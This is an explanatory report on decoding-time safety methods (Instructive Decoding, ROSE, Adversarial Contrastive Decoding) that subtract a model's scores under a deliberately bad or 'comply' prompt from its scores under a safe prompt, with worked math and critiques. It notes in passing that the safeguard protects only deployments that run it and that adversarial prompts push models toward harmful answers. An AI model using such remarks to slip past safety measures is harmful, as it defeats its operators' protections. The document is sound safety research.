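# Making language models safer by contrasting prompts during decoding: Instructive Decoding, ROSE and Adversarial Contrastive Decoding

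## Steering a model while it writes, and where the three methods came from

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each token it computes a score for every token that could come next. Prompt-based contrastive decoding is a family of techniques that adjust these scores without changing the model itself. At every step, they run the same model twice, once with a prompt that asks for the desired behaviour (the positive run) and once with a prompt that is garbled or asks for the opposite (the negative run). They then subtract a multiple of the negative run's scores from the positive run's scores before picking the next token.

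Three methods work this way. *Instructive Decoding* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used the subtraction to make models follow instructions more closely. *ROSE Doesn't Do That* (Zhong, Ding and colleagues, 2024) used it to reduce harmful answers. *Adversarial Contrastive Decoding* (ACD; Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) replaced the two hand-written prompts with learned ones.

### From scores to text

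Researchers call the pieces tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and the model has a fixed vocabulary of them, usually tens of thousands. Given the text so far, the model produces one number for each token in the vocabulary: its logit. A logit can be any size, positive or negative, and only the gaps between logits matter. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit *z* and dividing by the total:

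$$P(\text{token } i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If three candidate tokens have logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 1 to a token's logit multiplies its probability relative to any other token's by about 2.7. Changing a few logits by two or three points can therefore make an unlikely token the most likely one.

The program still has to choose a token. It can always take the one with the highest score, which is greedy decoding, or it can sample, drawing a token at random in proportion to the probabilities (usually after excluding the least likely tokens). Neither works well for long passages. In an example from *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), a large model put much of its probability on "Hawaii" and "Honolulu", which were already in the passage, so greedy decoding repeated them. Sampling risked picking "Washington",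 which made no sense there. The good continuation, "1961", had a probability of only 0.1.

Kim and colleagues mostly used greedy decoding in their tests, and Zhong and colleagues used it as their baseline. Under greedy decoding, a steering method affects the output only at steps where it changes which token ranks first. One such change can alter the rest of the answer, because every later token depends on the ones before it. For example, an answer that begins as a refusal will probably continue as one.

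Since the logits depend on all the preceding text, the easiest way to change them is to add text. A system prompt is text placed before the user's request that tells the model how to behave. Zhao and colleagues adopted one that asks for answers that are as helpful as possible "while being safe", and rules out harmful, unethical and illegal content. The model conditions on this prompt as it does on any other text, with no guarantee about how far the logits will move. Zhong and colleagues report that a safety prompt generally makes a safe response more likely, but that models sometimes produce the unwanted answer anyway. Subtracting a negative run amplifies the shift that a prompt causes.

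### Training for safety, and its price

The usual way to make a model safer is to train it further. A pretrained model continues whatever text it is given. Instruction tuning trains it on instructions paired with good responses, and if these include dangerous requests paired with refusals, the model also learns to refuse. In a further step, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses and mark the better one. Developers train a second model to predict those preferences, then train the language model to produce responses that the second model scores highly.

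Both procedures cost money and change the model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training. Zhong and colleagues call RLHF unstable and expensive, and its balance between helpfulness and harmlessness fragile. Zhao and colleagues add that several studies had found models became less safe after somebody fine-tuned them for another purpose, so the owner would have to repeat the safety training each time. Kim and colleagues, who were not concerned with safety, say that instruction tuning takes labour and another round of training for each new dataset, and that the improvement doesn't always justify the effort.

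How much these complaints matter depends on who is running the model. A method that works at decoding time is attractive to somebody who has downloaded an open model with little safety training and has no budget to add any. It saves less for a company that trains its models anyway. The argument about safety wearing off is also weaker than it first appears, because a decoding method protects only the deployment that runs it. Anyone else with a copy of the weights can decode in the ordinary way.

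### Earlier ways of subtracting bad text

*Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing* (Schick, Udupa and Schütze, 2021), the oldest direct predecessor of the three methods, already used a bad prompt and a single model. Schick, Udupa and Schütze first tested whether language models could classify text as toxic, threatening or obscene. They appended a question, such as whether the text contained a threat, and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, did no better than chance. The largest version agreed with Perspective API, an automatic toxicity scorer, 72.7% of the time on average, and the largest version of Google's T5 reached 87.3%.

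If a model has that information, a decoding program can use it. Schick and colleagues ran the model on the plain text, then again with a sentence in front saying that what followed contained, for example, a threat. If the added sentence made a word more probable, the program reduced the word's plain-text probability by multiplying it by $e^{\lambda\Delta}$. Here Δ is the plain-text probability minus the higher probability with the added sentence, so it is negative, and λ sets the strength of the reduction. All other words kept their probabilities relative to one another. This is gentler than the later subtraction, which also promotes any token that the negative run scores unusually low.

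Asking directly for clean text had two problems. Language models of the time handled negation badly. Also, a text introduced as "not racist" is probably about race in some way, since nobody would introduce a remark about the weather like that. The direct request therefore changes the probability of every word, while the indirect method changes only the probabilities of suspect words.

Self-debiasing worked, within limits. On 1,225 prompts known for drawing toxic text out of many models, GPT-2's continuations showed a given unwanted attribute 39.4% of the time on average, according to Perspective API. Self-debiasing cut that to 28.8% at a mild setting and 17.6% at the strongest. The strongest setting also raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, from 17.5 to 21.4. Human raters who read continuations of 100 of the prompts also found the attributes half as common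 after self-debiasing. But they found them in only 25.2% of the untreated continuations, compared with 43.8% for Perspective API. This gap matters for the later papers, which also rely on automatic judges. Schick and colleagues warned that the method often suppressed harmless words and that nobody should use it as the only safeguard.

Two months later, in May 2021, a second group reached for separate models. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, argued that retraining the largest models was moving out of most researchers' reach, and that small models could steer them from outside. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on about 160,000 online comments that human annotators had marked as toxic (the "anti-expert") and another on about 1.4 million that no annotator had marked (the "expert"). At each step they added to the main model's logits the difference between the two:

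$$z + \alpha\,(z^{+} - z^{-})$$

Here *z* is the main model's logits, *z*⁺ the expert's and *z*⁻ the anti-expert's. Liu and colleagues set α to 2 and drew 25 continuations for each of 10,000 harmless prompts. The chance that at least one of the 25 was toxic fell from 52% to about 13%, while the output's perplexity, as scored by a larger model, rose from 25 to 32.

One of their side experiments resembles the later methods. They replaced the expert with the main model, so the toxic model they subtracted was the only addition. The chance of toxic text still fell, to 19%, but perplexity rose to 52. Liu and colleagues attributed this to a poorer contrast. A model trained on toxic comments is more toxic than the main model, but it also sounds more like a comment section, and the subtraction penalises both. Two models trained on the same sort of comments share that style, so it cancels out. Running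 one model under two prompts should produce much of that cancellation automatically, but only to the extent that the prompts differ solely in the behaviour at issue.

In October 2022, Li and colleagues gave the technique its usual name, contrastive decoding, and used it to improve prose rather than safety. They took their negative scores from a much smaller model, the "amateur", reasoning that small models repeat themselves and become incoherent more often than large ones. With a 13-billion-parameter expert and a 125-million-parameter amateur from the same family, the program chose tokens whose log-probability under the expert most exceeded that under the amateur. Averaged over their tests, human raters preferred the result for coherence 2.6 times as often as text from nucleus sampling, the standard method of the time.

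Ranking tokens only by the difference between the expert's and amateur's scores can favour implausible ones. Li and colleagues give the example of "NetMessage", which ranked first even though the expert gave it a probability of only three in a billion, because the amateur's probability was tens of thousands of times smaller. To prevent this, they added a plausibility mask, which keeps only tokens that the expert gives at least a tenth of the probability of its most likely token. They also briefly noted that the expert and amateur could be the same model, with the amateur given less of the preceding text.

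That special case became the main idea of *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Sanchez, Fan and colleagues, June 2023), which borrowed a technique from image generation. An image generator can follow its caption more faithfully if it computes its output with and without the caption, then moves further in the direction of the difference. Image models need special training for this, but language models don't, because leaving out the prompt just means starting from a shorter text.

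Sanchez and colleagues also tried a negative prompt in place of no prompt. They took a small chatbot, GPT4All, and subtracted its scores under its default system prompt from its scores under an edited one that called for, say, a sad response. Human voters then compared the results with ordinary sampling in a blind test. At the best contrast strength, the contrasted answer won 75% of votes for following the edited prompt better, and it was no less relevant to the user's question. At higher strengths, relevance began to fall. The study was small (611 votes spread over six strengths), and its prompts concerned tone and style. The researchers said they had not tested the method against prompts meant to override a model's safety training and could not call it free of risk.

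### Instructive Decoding, ROSE and ACD

By the summer of 2023, most of the parts of these methods had been published: using a single model, giving it two system prompts, subtracting one run from the other, and (since 2021) prompting a model for the text one wants to avoid. The remaining step was to put a deliberately bad instruction into the negative run of a chat model and test what it could do.

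Instructive Decoding, from November 2023, did this for a purpose unrelated to safety. Kim and colleagues, at the Korean institute KAIST, wanted instruction-tuned models to handle unfamiliar tasks such as correcting grammar, tagging keywords and writing titles. They adapted contrastive decoding but objected to its need for two models, so they used a "noisy instruction" to make one model serve as its own amateur. The noisy instruction could be the original shortened and shuffled, no instruction at all, random words, or an instruction to do the opposite. They measured success by comparing the outputs with reference answers. A good score means that the model did the task it was given, and would mean the same if the task were harmful.

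ROSE followed in February 2024 and made safety the goal. Its negative run uses a reverse prompt, a system prompt that asks for the opposite of safe behaviour. Zhong and colleagues claimed two differences from DExperts. ROSE needs no specially trained toxic model, and they tested it on larger and more complex models than GPT-2. The first difference is convenient, although Schick and colleagues had also managed without a toxic model. The second is somewhat overstated, since Liu and colleagues had also steered a version of GPT-3 through OpenAI's public interface, with similar results. The problem itself arguably changed more. DExperts kept a model from producing abusive text as it continued a harmless passage for 20 tokens, whereas ROSE was supposed to stop a chatbot from answering when a user asks how to build a bomb.

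Zhao and colleagues, who posted ACD in June 2024, give a different account of ROSE's origins, writing that it "directly applies Instructive Decoding to LLM safety". That description fits. The Instructive Decoding and ROSE papers both take their motivation from anchoring, the psychological finding that an irrelevant starting point sways people's judgments, and both try random words and opposites in the negative run. Zhao and colleagues objected that both methods need prompts written by hand and that the results vary with the wording. ACD instead learns two soft prompts, which consist of vectors rather than words: a Safeguarding Prompt that leads the model to refuse harmful requests and an Adversarial Prompt that leads it to comply. Unlike the earlier methods, ACD therefore needs some training, but by their figures this takes under three minutes per model, and it leaves the weights unchanged.

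ACD is easy to mistake for two separate methods because its paper's title, author list and first author have all changed. Its developers retitled the paper when they revised it in December 2025, and it appeared on 14 March 2026 in the proceedings of AAAI, a large general conference on artificial intelligence, as *Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Contrasting Safe and Harmful Distributions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The models tested are older than the publication date suggests. The main experiment in the June 2024 version used Llama 2, Llama 3, Bloom, Guanaco, Vicuna and Mistral, open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters that were all available by spring 2024.

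## The subtraction that all three methods perform

Once they have a bad prompt, Instructive Decoding, ROSE and ACD all use it in the same simple subtraction. This subtraction has some consequences that the three papers mostly don't mention, and it directly explains a few of their odder results.

### One decoding step

The program prepares two input texts. Both contain the user's request, and both will contain the answer as it grows. Only the prompt differs. The program runs the model on both texts, which roughly doubles the computation, and obtains two logits for every token in the vocabulary. It multiplies the negative run's logits by the contrast weight α and subtracts them:

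$$z^{\text{final}} = z^{+} - \alpha\, z^{-}$$

The program then picks a token by its final logit, appends it to both texts and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

The papers present the subtraction with small differences. Kim and colleagues write ε where the other two papers write α. Zhong and colleagues give a formula for sampling from the softmax of the final logits, but their pseudo-code takes the top token. Zhao and colleagues also describe sampling from the final logits, but they use greedy search for every response in their experiments. Softmax doesn't change the order of the tokens, so greedy decoding gives the same result without it.

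The program appends each chosen token to both texts, so the negative run never generates its own answer. It only scores continuations of an answer that the subtraction has already shaped. If that answer begins with "Sorry", a language model will usually give high scores to the rest of an apology, even under a prompt designed to elicit harmful answers. The two sets of logits then become similar and the contrast shrinks. The same thing can happen when the answer begins "Sure, here is", because the positive run is then also continuing an answer that complies. Most of the steering therefore usually has to happen in the first few tokens, although a strong enough bad prompt can still favour "but here is how" after an apology.

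### A worked example

Suppose a user asks for something harmful, and only three tokens could plausibly begin the answer. The logits below are invented, and α is 0.5.

| Token | Positive logit | Negative logit | Final logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 5.0 | 6.5 | 1.75 | 63% | 10% |
| "Sorry" | 4.4 | 1.0 | 3.9 | 34% | 85% |
| "The" | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3% | 5% |

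With the safe prompt alone, "Sure" scores highest, so greedy decoding starts to comply. The subtraction puts "Sorry" far ahead, mainly because the bad prompt made "Sure" so likely. The two tokens tie when 5.0 − 6.5α = 4.4 − α, which gives an α of about 0.11, and under greedy decoding any higher value makes "Sorry" the first word. Such a small α is enough because the safe prompt had already brought "Sorry" within 0.6 points of "Sure". If "Sure" had led by four points, an α of 0.5 would have left it in front.

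The token "The" has the same logit in both runs, but its probability rises slightly because the subtraction shrinks the differences between tokens' logits as well as favouring the safe tokens.

### What the formula does to the probabilities

A logit is the logarithm of a token's probability plus a constant that is the same for every token at that step. The constants cancel in the softmax, so subtracting logits amounts to dividing probabilities:

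$$P^{\text{final}}(i) \;\propto\; \frac{P^{+}(i)}{P^{-}(i)^{\alpha}}$$

The right-hand side splits into two factors:

$$\frac{P^{+}(i)}{P^{-}(i)^{\alpha}} \;=\; P^{+}(i)^{\,1-\alpha} \times \left(\frac{P^{+}(i)}{P^{-}(i)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The first factor is the probability under the good prompt, and the second is the ratio of the probabilities under the two prompts. The contrast weight α sets the balance between them. Only the first factor counts at α = 0, the two have equal weight at α = 0.5, and only the ratio counts at α = 1, which is the score Li and colleagues used with their large and small models.

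Bayes' rule gives the ratio a meaning. Imagine a reader who sees the answer appear one token at a time and has to guess which of the two prompts is in use. With everything conditional on the text so far,

$$\frac{P(\text{token}\mid\text{good})}{P(\text{token}\mid\text{bad})} \;=\; \frac{P(\text{good}\mid\text{token})}{P(\text{bad}\mid\text{token})} \;\Big/\; \frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})}$$

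The ratio is the factor by which the next token changes the reader's odds in favour of the good prompt. In the example, "Sorry" has a probability of 34% under the good prompt and 0.4% under the bad one, so it multiplies the odds by about 85. "Sure" multiplies them by about 0.6, which is mild evidence for the bad prompt. The subtraction therefore promotes tokens that are evidence for the good prompt. This also helps explain why the contrast shrinks once a refusal has begun, because the words after "Sorry" add little evidence about which prompt was used.

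The subtraction acts on every difference between the two runs, including ones unrelated to safety, such as a more formal tone, so a token can be evidence of the good prompt without being safe. DExperts had the same problem with comment-section style.

The three methods' formula is a rescaled version of the classifier-free guidance that Sanchez and colleagues applied to language models:

$$z^{\text{guided}} = (1+\gamma)\,z^{+} - \gamma\, z^{-}$$

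If γ = α/(1 − α), multiplying this expression by (1 − α) gives *z*⁺ − α*z*⁻. An α of 0.3 corresponds to a γ of 0.43, an α of 0.5 to a γ of 1, and an α of 0.7 to a γ of 2.33. (Sanchez and colleagues write γ for what is 1 + γ here, so the value of 1.5 they used on standard benchmarks corresponds to an α of one third.) Because γ rises more steeply as α approaches 1, raising α from 0.5 to 0.7 more than doubles the guidance.

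Because of this equivalence, results from the guidance literature also apply to these methods, including some on later models. In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) studied how well models obey system prompts taken from real applications, including when users make conflicting requests. They report that classifier-free guidance and training on realistic examples were among the measures that improved obedience considerably, but conclude that no current technique made it reliable.

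### Flattening, and why greedy decoding hides it

Multiplying every logit by the same positive number leaves their order unchanged, so the three methods produce the same output as guidance with the matching γ when decoding is greedy. The equivalence fails under sampling because the factor (1 − α) shrinks all the gaps between logits.

When the two runs give identical logits, guidance changes nothing, since (1 + γ)*z* − γ*z* = *z*, but the subtraction leaves (1 − α)*z*. The temperature is the number that logits are divided by before the softmax, and raising it makes sampling more random. The subtraction therefore raises the temperature from 1 to 1/(1 − α) at every step where the prompts make no difference. Suppose that, some way into a refusal, both runs give one token a logit of 8 and the only other candidate a logit of 6. The first token's probability should be 88%, but at α = 0.5 it drops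 to 73%.

The table shows how the first step of the worked example changes with α.

| α | Equivalent γ | Temperature where runs agree | "Sure" | "Sorry" | "The" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 63% | 34% | 3% |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 1.43 | 25% | 71% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 10% | 85% | 5% |
| 0.7 | 2.33 | 3.33 | 4% | 92% | 4% |

Guidance at γ = 1, without the flattening, would have given "Sorry" 98% instead of 85%. Sanchez and colleagues found that guidance decreases entropy, concentrating probability on fewer tokens, whereas Kim and colleagues describe a "smoothing effect" in Instructive Decoding. Both can be right, because the two formulas differ by this flattening factor.

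Kim and colleagues found in a side experiment that smoothing can lower scores. With greedy decoding, their 3-billion-parameter model scored 45.36 on Rouge-L, a measure of overlap with a reference answer. Instructive Decoding raised this to 46.35 when the negative run had no instruction and 46.46 when it had random words. When they instead sampled at a temperature of 0.7 from the 40 most likely tokens, the ordinary model scored 43.17 and both versions of Instructive Decoding scored about 41.6. They attributed Instructive Decoding's lower scores to the top-ranked tokens losing probability, which made poorer tokens more likely to be drawn.

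The algebra supports them and gives the size of the effect. If they kept their usual weight of 0.3, their temperature setting of 0.7 was effectively 0.7/(1 − 0.3) = 1.0 wherever the runs agreed. Anyone who wants to sample with one of these methods can cancel the flattening by dividing the final logits by (1 − α), or equivalently by using the guidance form. That would fix the temperature, but it wouldn't make sampling a good choice for tasks with one right answer.

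Instructive Decoding reports another result that fits this pattern. When the negative run included the original instruction as well as the noisy one, the model's true-or-false answers became less extreme but did not flip between true and false, and the benefit disappeared. Two runs that contain the same instruction will mostly agree, so subtracting one from the other does little except flatten the output distribution.

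At α = 1, identical logits cancel and every token gets the same score. Above 1, (1 − α) is negative, so the order reverses and greedy decoding would pick the least likely token in the vocabulary. In practice the logits are never identical, so the failure is less clear-cut. But the prompt hardly matters at most steps of a long answer, such as the second half of a word or the "of" in "in terms of", and a weight above 1 damages those steps.

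### Nonsense tokens and the plausibility mask

The ratio can be very large for a token that is unlikely under both prompts. Suppose the worked example had a fourth token, a stray piece of computer code with a logit of −3 in the positive run and −14 in the negative run. Its probability under the safe prompt would be about 1 in 5,000. But its final logit at α = 0.5 would be −3 + 7 = 4.0, higher than the 3.9 of "Sorry", so the answer would begin with the stray code.

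The plausibility mask that Li and colleagues devised for their "NetMessage" problem removes such tokens before the subtraction. *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding* (2022) contains the rule as a formula. With β for the required fraction of the top token's probability, a token stays only if

$$P^{+}(i) \;\geq\; \beta \,\max_j P^{+}(j)$$

With β at 0.1, the usual value, a token is kept if its positive logit is within about 2.3 of the highest, which puts the cutoff in the example at 2.7. This removes the stray code and also "The", which was harmless. "Sure" and "Sorry" remain, and "Sorry" gets 90% of the probability.

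The published algorithms of Instructive Decoding and ROSE contain no mask, and neither does ACD's formula. Kim and colleagues used one, with β = 0.1, only when they compared their method with contrastive decoding itself. Omitting the mask is less risky than the example suggests, because when α is below 1, the factor *P*⁺(*i*)^(1−α) still penalizes implausible tokens. If a token is a thousand times less likely than its rival under the good prompt, it must be more than a million times less likely under the bad prompt to win at α = 0.5. That threshold falls to about 19,000 at α = 0.7 and to 1,000 at α = 1. "NetMessage" came first at a weight of 1, but with the same probabilities and a weight of 0.5, an ordinary token that both models gave a 30% chance would have beaten it by a factor of more than 50. Even with an 11-point gap between its two logits, the stray code in the example takes the lead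 only when α is above 0.49.

A mask would also create a safety risk, because it determines which tokens are plausible from the positive run alone and can therefore block a refusal. Suppose the logit of "Sorry" in the positive run were 2.5 instead of 4.4, as might happen in a model with hardly any safety training. Without a mask, "Sorry" would still win at α = 0.5, with 2.0 against 1.75 for "Sure". With the mask, "Sorry" would fall below the cutoff of 2.7 and the program would comply. The mask limits how far the contrast can change the model's choice of token, which helps fluency but reduces safety when the model's first choice is harmful.

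### How large the contrast weight should be

All three groups tried a range of weights, and each found that performance rises and then falls. Kim and colleagues tested weights from −0.5 to 0.5 in steps of 0.01, with no instruction in the negative run. Scores fell when the weight was negative, as expected, because a negative weight adds the negative run instead of subtracting it. Scores were stable between 0.1 and 0.4 and got worse above that. Most of the paper's experiments use 0.3.

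Zhong and colleagues tested weights from −0.5 to 1.1 in steps of 0.2. They used Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-tuned version of Meta's LLaMA, and CValues, a set of 1,712 classification questions about safety and responsibility. Accuracy rose steadily up to a weight of 0.7 but was lower at 1.1, where, they write, the logits of normal tokens are "seriously disturbed". They chose 0.7 for classification and 0.5 for generating text. The sweep they describe covers only classification, so it doesn't support the lower weight for generation, but that choice makes sense. A written answer has hundreds of steps where the prompt doesn't matter, and a high weight brings each of them closer to the point where the ranking of tokens breaks down. This is less of a risk in classification, where a single token can settle the answer at a step where the prompt does matter.

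For ACD, Zhao and colleagues varied the weight on versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 whose instruction tuning had contained no safety examples, using three sets of harmful requests. As the weight increased, the harmless rate rose and then fell. They attribute this to small weights leaving too much of the harmful behaviour in place and large weights suppressing good candidate tokens along with the bad. They recommend a weight of 0.4 or 0.5 and used 0.5 throughout.

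These weights can't be compared directly across methods. The subtraction changes the final ranking by the weight α times the gaps between the negative run's logits, and the size of those gaps depends on the prompt. An adversarial prompt that puts "Sure" six points ahead of "Sorry" affects the ranking more at 0.3 than a blank prompt that puts it one point ahead does at 0.7. The tests also measured different things: overlap with reference answers, accuracy on classification questions, and a model judge's verdict on harm. The one result they reliably share is that no weight near or above 1 was best, which the formula gives a reason to expect.

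### Whether the gains are side effects

Contrastive decoding is also popular for models that describe images, which often mention objects that aren't there. The usual remedy is to run the model a second time on a corrupted input, which should make these hallucinations more likely, and subtract the result. Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, argued that this remedy doesn't work and that two side effects account for its good scores. The methods they examined use the guidance form, usually with γ set to 1. Under greedy decoding, this is equivalent to the subtraction in ROSE or ACD at 0.5, so the criticism is relevant here.

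Their first side effect is a shift towards answering "yes". The main benchmark, POPE, asks yes-or-no questions such as whether there is a chair in the picture, and the right answer is "yes" half the time. On one part of it, the model LLaVA-v1.5-7B answered "yes" to only 39.2% of questions and got 87.1% right. Visual Contrastive Decoding, which adds noise to the image in the negative run, raised the "yes" rate to 46.4% and accuracy to 88.6%. On another part, where the model already answered "yes" too often, the method raised that rate further, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%. The model mostly answered "no" when given the noisy image, so subtracting that run's output favoured "yes" whatever the picture contained. Yin and colleagues then tried two sham methods unrelated to hallucination. On the first part of the benchmark, accuracy was 87.6% when the prompt asked the model to answer "yes"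 if possible, and 89.6% when close calls were switched to "yes".

The second side effect comes from the plausibility mask. If the correct answer is "no" and the model gives "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%, sampling gives the wrong answer about one time in eleven. A mask with a threshold of one tenth removes "yes", which prevents the error without any contrast. On three sets of questions, the mask alone raised LLaVA's accuracy under sampling by 1.6, 1.3 and 1.2 points, compared with 2.8, 1.4 and 1.3 for the full method. Yin and colleagues say that the mask accounts for nearly all the gain, which is true for two of the sets but not for the first. Their stronger evidence comes from comparing greedy decoding with and without Visual Contrastive Decoding, which made the captions contain more invented objects.

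In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) replaced the contrast with one constant that shifted the balance between "yes" and "no" equally on all 9,000 questions. The best constant reached 86.86% accuracy, beating greedy decoding (85.49%) and all three contrastive methods they tested. They found it by trying many values on the benchmark itself, which somewhat inflates its accuracy. In captioning, random noise of about the same size as the contrast did at least as well.

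One of their three methods, Instruction Contrastive Decoding (distinct from Instructive Decoding), corrupts only the text prompt, so it is the most similar to the methods in this report. It lowered the score of "yes" by 0.17 on average when the model was hallucinating and by 0.06 when the model was right. A typical answer needed a shift of 3.16 to flip, so this difference of 0.11 could hardly matter. Bendre and colleagues explain that the negative run still receives the intact image, so both runs contain the information about whether the object is there, and the subtraction cancels it.

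The part of this criticism about the mask does not apply to the three methods' main results, which were obtained without a mask and compare greedy decoding with greedy decoding. In the one sampling experiment described above, Instructive Decoding reduced performance.

The one-way shift is harder to dismiss. Kim and colleagues observed that their model often settled on one label in true-or-false tasks, and that subtracting an "opposite" instruction produced a more even mix. They say this corrects a bias. That may be true, but Yin and colleagues saw the same effect on POPE, where a more even mix of answers raised accuracy without improving the model's understanding of the picture. Nearly half of the 119 tasks in the Instructive Decoding tests were classification tasks, so some of the average improvement could have come from a more even mix of labels.

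For safety, the corresponding worry is that the subtraction pushes every request equally towards refusal. Suppose the bad prompt works perfectly and makes the model comply with everything, so that the negative run puts "Sure" 5.5 points ahead of "Sorry" on every request, as it did in the worked example. At α = 0.5, the program then refuses whenever the positive run puts "Sure" less than 2.75 points ahead. Because this threshold is the same for every request, only the positive run helps distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Adding a constant 2.75 to the logit of "Sorry" would produce the same first word with one run instead of two.

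Such a push could still be useful. If a model ranks requests correctly by danger but refuses too few of them, moving the threshold is the right repair. But any push towards refusal raises the score on a benchmark made up entirely of harmful requests, just as any push towards "yes" raises it on a benchmark where the model says "no" too often. The main experiments on ROSE and ACD do not include the constant as a control, so their harmless rates do not show whether the contrast is selective or just lowers the bar for refusing. Testing harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones could show which it is, because "Sure" leads by only a point or two on those requests.

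## Instructive Decoding: subtracting the response to a noisy instruction

Instructive Decoding is meant for unfamiliar tasks, where a model has only a written description to go by. Kim, Kim and colleagues first released the work in 2023 as *Distort, Distract, Decode*, then presented it under its present title at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2024.

Instruction-tuned models often give a plausible answer that ignores part of an unfamiliar instruction. In an example from Kim and colleagues' conference slides, the instruction was to complete "The man signed the document, so" with a likely result. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote "he signed it." With Instructive Decoding, it wrote "he was officially the new president", which is an odd guess but, unlike the first answer, is a result.

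Kim and colleagues were inspired by anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to sway people's estimates. They reasoned that a bad instruction would sway a model's predictions in a similar way, and that subtracting those predictions would leave more of the effect of the real instruction. The method doesn't depend on this analogy, since a language model conditions on all of its context.

Their direct evidence for anchoring is a plot of the internal representations of their 11-billion-parameter model. Different noisy instructions formed separate clusters, but some clusters overlapped for keyword tagging, which they say explains why scores fell on that task. This explanation doesn't fit the plotted model well, because its keyword-tagging scores changed by less than a point, rising with two of the noisy instructions and falling with the other two. Scores fell clearly only in the smaller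 models.

### Four ways to spoil an instruction

Kim and colleagues illustrate their noisy instructions with a paraphrasing task. Hugging Face's *task442 com qa paraphrase question generation*, a public copy of the task's data, includes the question "what oceans does iceland border?" and the accepted answer "what oceans border iceland?". Both runs receive the question, but only the positive run receives the real instruction. The first row below shows how that instruction begins. The shuffled and random-word entries are invented examples.

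| Version | Text placed before the question |
|---|---|
| Original (positive run) | "Given a question, generate a paraphrase of that question" and further details |
| Truncated and shuffled | "question paraphrase that a generate" |
| Null | Nothing |
| Random words | "lantern" |
| Opposite | "Always respond with the opposite of what you're asked. You never get it right." |

The opposite instruction replaces the real one, so the prompt for the negative run doesn't describe the task to be reversed. It contains only a question about Iceland and an instruction to be contrary, so the model has to infer the task from the question. In this respect, the opposite instruction is like the null version, which also leaves out the task description.

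The form of the noise made little difference. One random word worked slightly better than a hundred (46.46 against 46.11 for the 3-billion-parameter model, on the scale explained below). Changing how much of the instruction was cut before shuffling moved that model's score between 46.21 and 46.67, with no clear trend. The opposite instruction scored 46.69 for this model, a negligible lead over the best shuffled version.

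### The test and its scoring

For the main experiment, Kim and colleagues used a public benchmark that Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Super-NaturalInstructions*. It contains 1,616 language tasks with written definitions that average 57 words. Eighty-eight contributors supplied the tasks, and other contributors reviewed them. Wang and colleagues reserved 119 English tasks in 12 categories for testing, with at most 100 examples per task. They excluded from training any task that shared a source dataset with a test task, which left 757 English training tasks.

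Three of the models Kim and colleagues tested are from the Tk-Instruct family, versions of Google's T5 trained on those 757 tasks. They have 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. The fourth, OpenSNI-7B, is Meta's LLaMA trained on the same collection. All four had therefore been trained on the benchmark's format but not on its test tasks. Kim and colleagues set the contrast weight to 0.3 and gave the models only the definition, with no worked examples.

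To compute the Rouge-L score, a program finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both the answer and the reference in the same order, allowing gaps. If that sequence has *L* words, the answer has *c* words and the reference has *r*, the score is

$$\text{Rouge-L} = \frac{2L}{c+r}$$

usually multiplied by 100. One question in the paraphrasing task is "what is north las vegas population?", and the reference is "what is the population of north las vegas nevada?". A model that just repeats the question has five words in the right order ("what is north las vegas"), from an answer of six words and a reference of nine. It gets 2 × 5/15, or 67 points, without paraphrasing anything.

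Wang and colleagues knew that copying the input scores well on tasks such as question rewriting and grammar correction. They chose Rouge-L because it can score every kind of task, and they found that it ranked models on classification tasks in much the same order as accuracy. But a method can get a lower Rouge-L score because it makes a model attempt a task that the model previously did not attempt.

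### What improved

Every noisy instruction raised the overall score of every model.

| Model | Ordinary decoding | Truncated and shuffled | Null | Random word | Opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tk-Instruct, 770M | 41.10 | 41.68 | 41.79 | 41.77 | 42.21 |
| Tk-Instruct, 3B | 45.36 | 46.37 | 46.35 | 46.46 | 46.69 |
| Tk-Instruct, 11B | 46.01 | 46.98 | 47.29 | 47.26 | 47.43 |
| OpenSNI-7B | 48.05 | 48.46 | 49.04 | 49.00 | 49.47 |

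The gains with the opposite instruction are between 1.1 and 1.4 points. Kim and colleagues also report that the noisy instructions that hurt performance most when used alone gave the largest gains when subtracted. They emphasise that the 3B model with Instructive Decoding beat the 11B model without it, but the two models were only 0.65 points apart to begin with.

In another experiment, OpenSNI-7B scored 47.85 with prompts in the benchmark's format and 46.20 with prompts in the format its developers had trained it on, so changing the format made about as much difference as Instructive Decoding. (The first figure should match the 48.05 in the main results, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.) Instructive Decoding improved the score in both formats, and it helped more in the format with the lower score, where the opposite instruction raised it to 48.94.

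Alpaca-7B, which was not trained on the benchmark's tasks, gained the most. Its score rose from 23.61 to 31.38 with the opposite instruction, and nearly as much with no instruction in the negative run. T0-3B, which was also not trained on these tasks, rose from 26.58 to 29.46. Kim and colleagues conclude that the method helps most when the test differs from the training data. The method may also have changed the form of Alpaca's answers. Under Rouge-L, "The answer is True" scores only 40 against the reference "True", so a model that answers in sentences loses most of its points even when it is right. If the contrast shortened Alpaca's answers, its score would rise even if the answers were correct no more often. Kim and colleagues compared answer lengths for three other models, but not for Alpaca.

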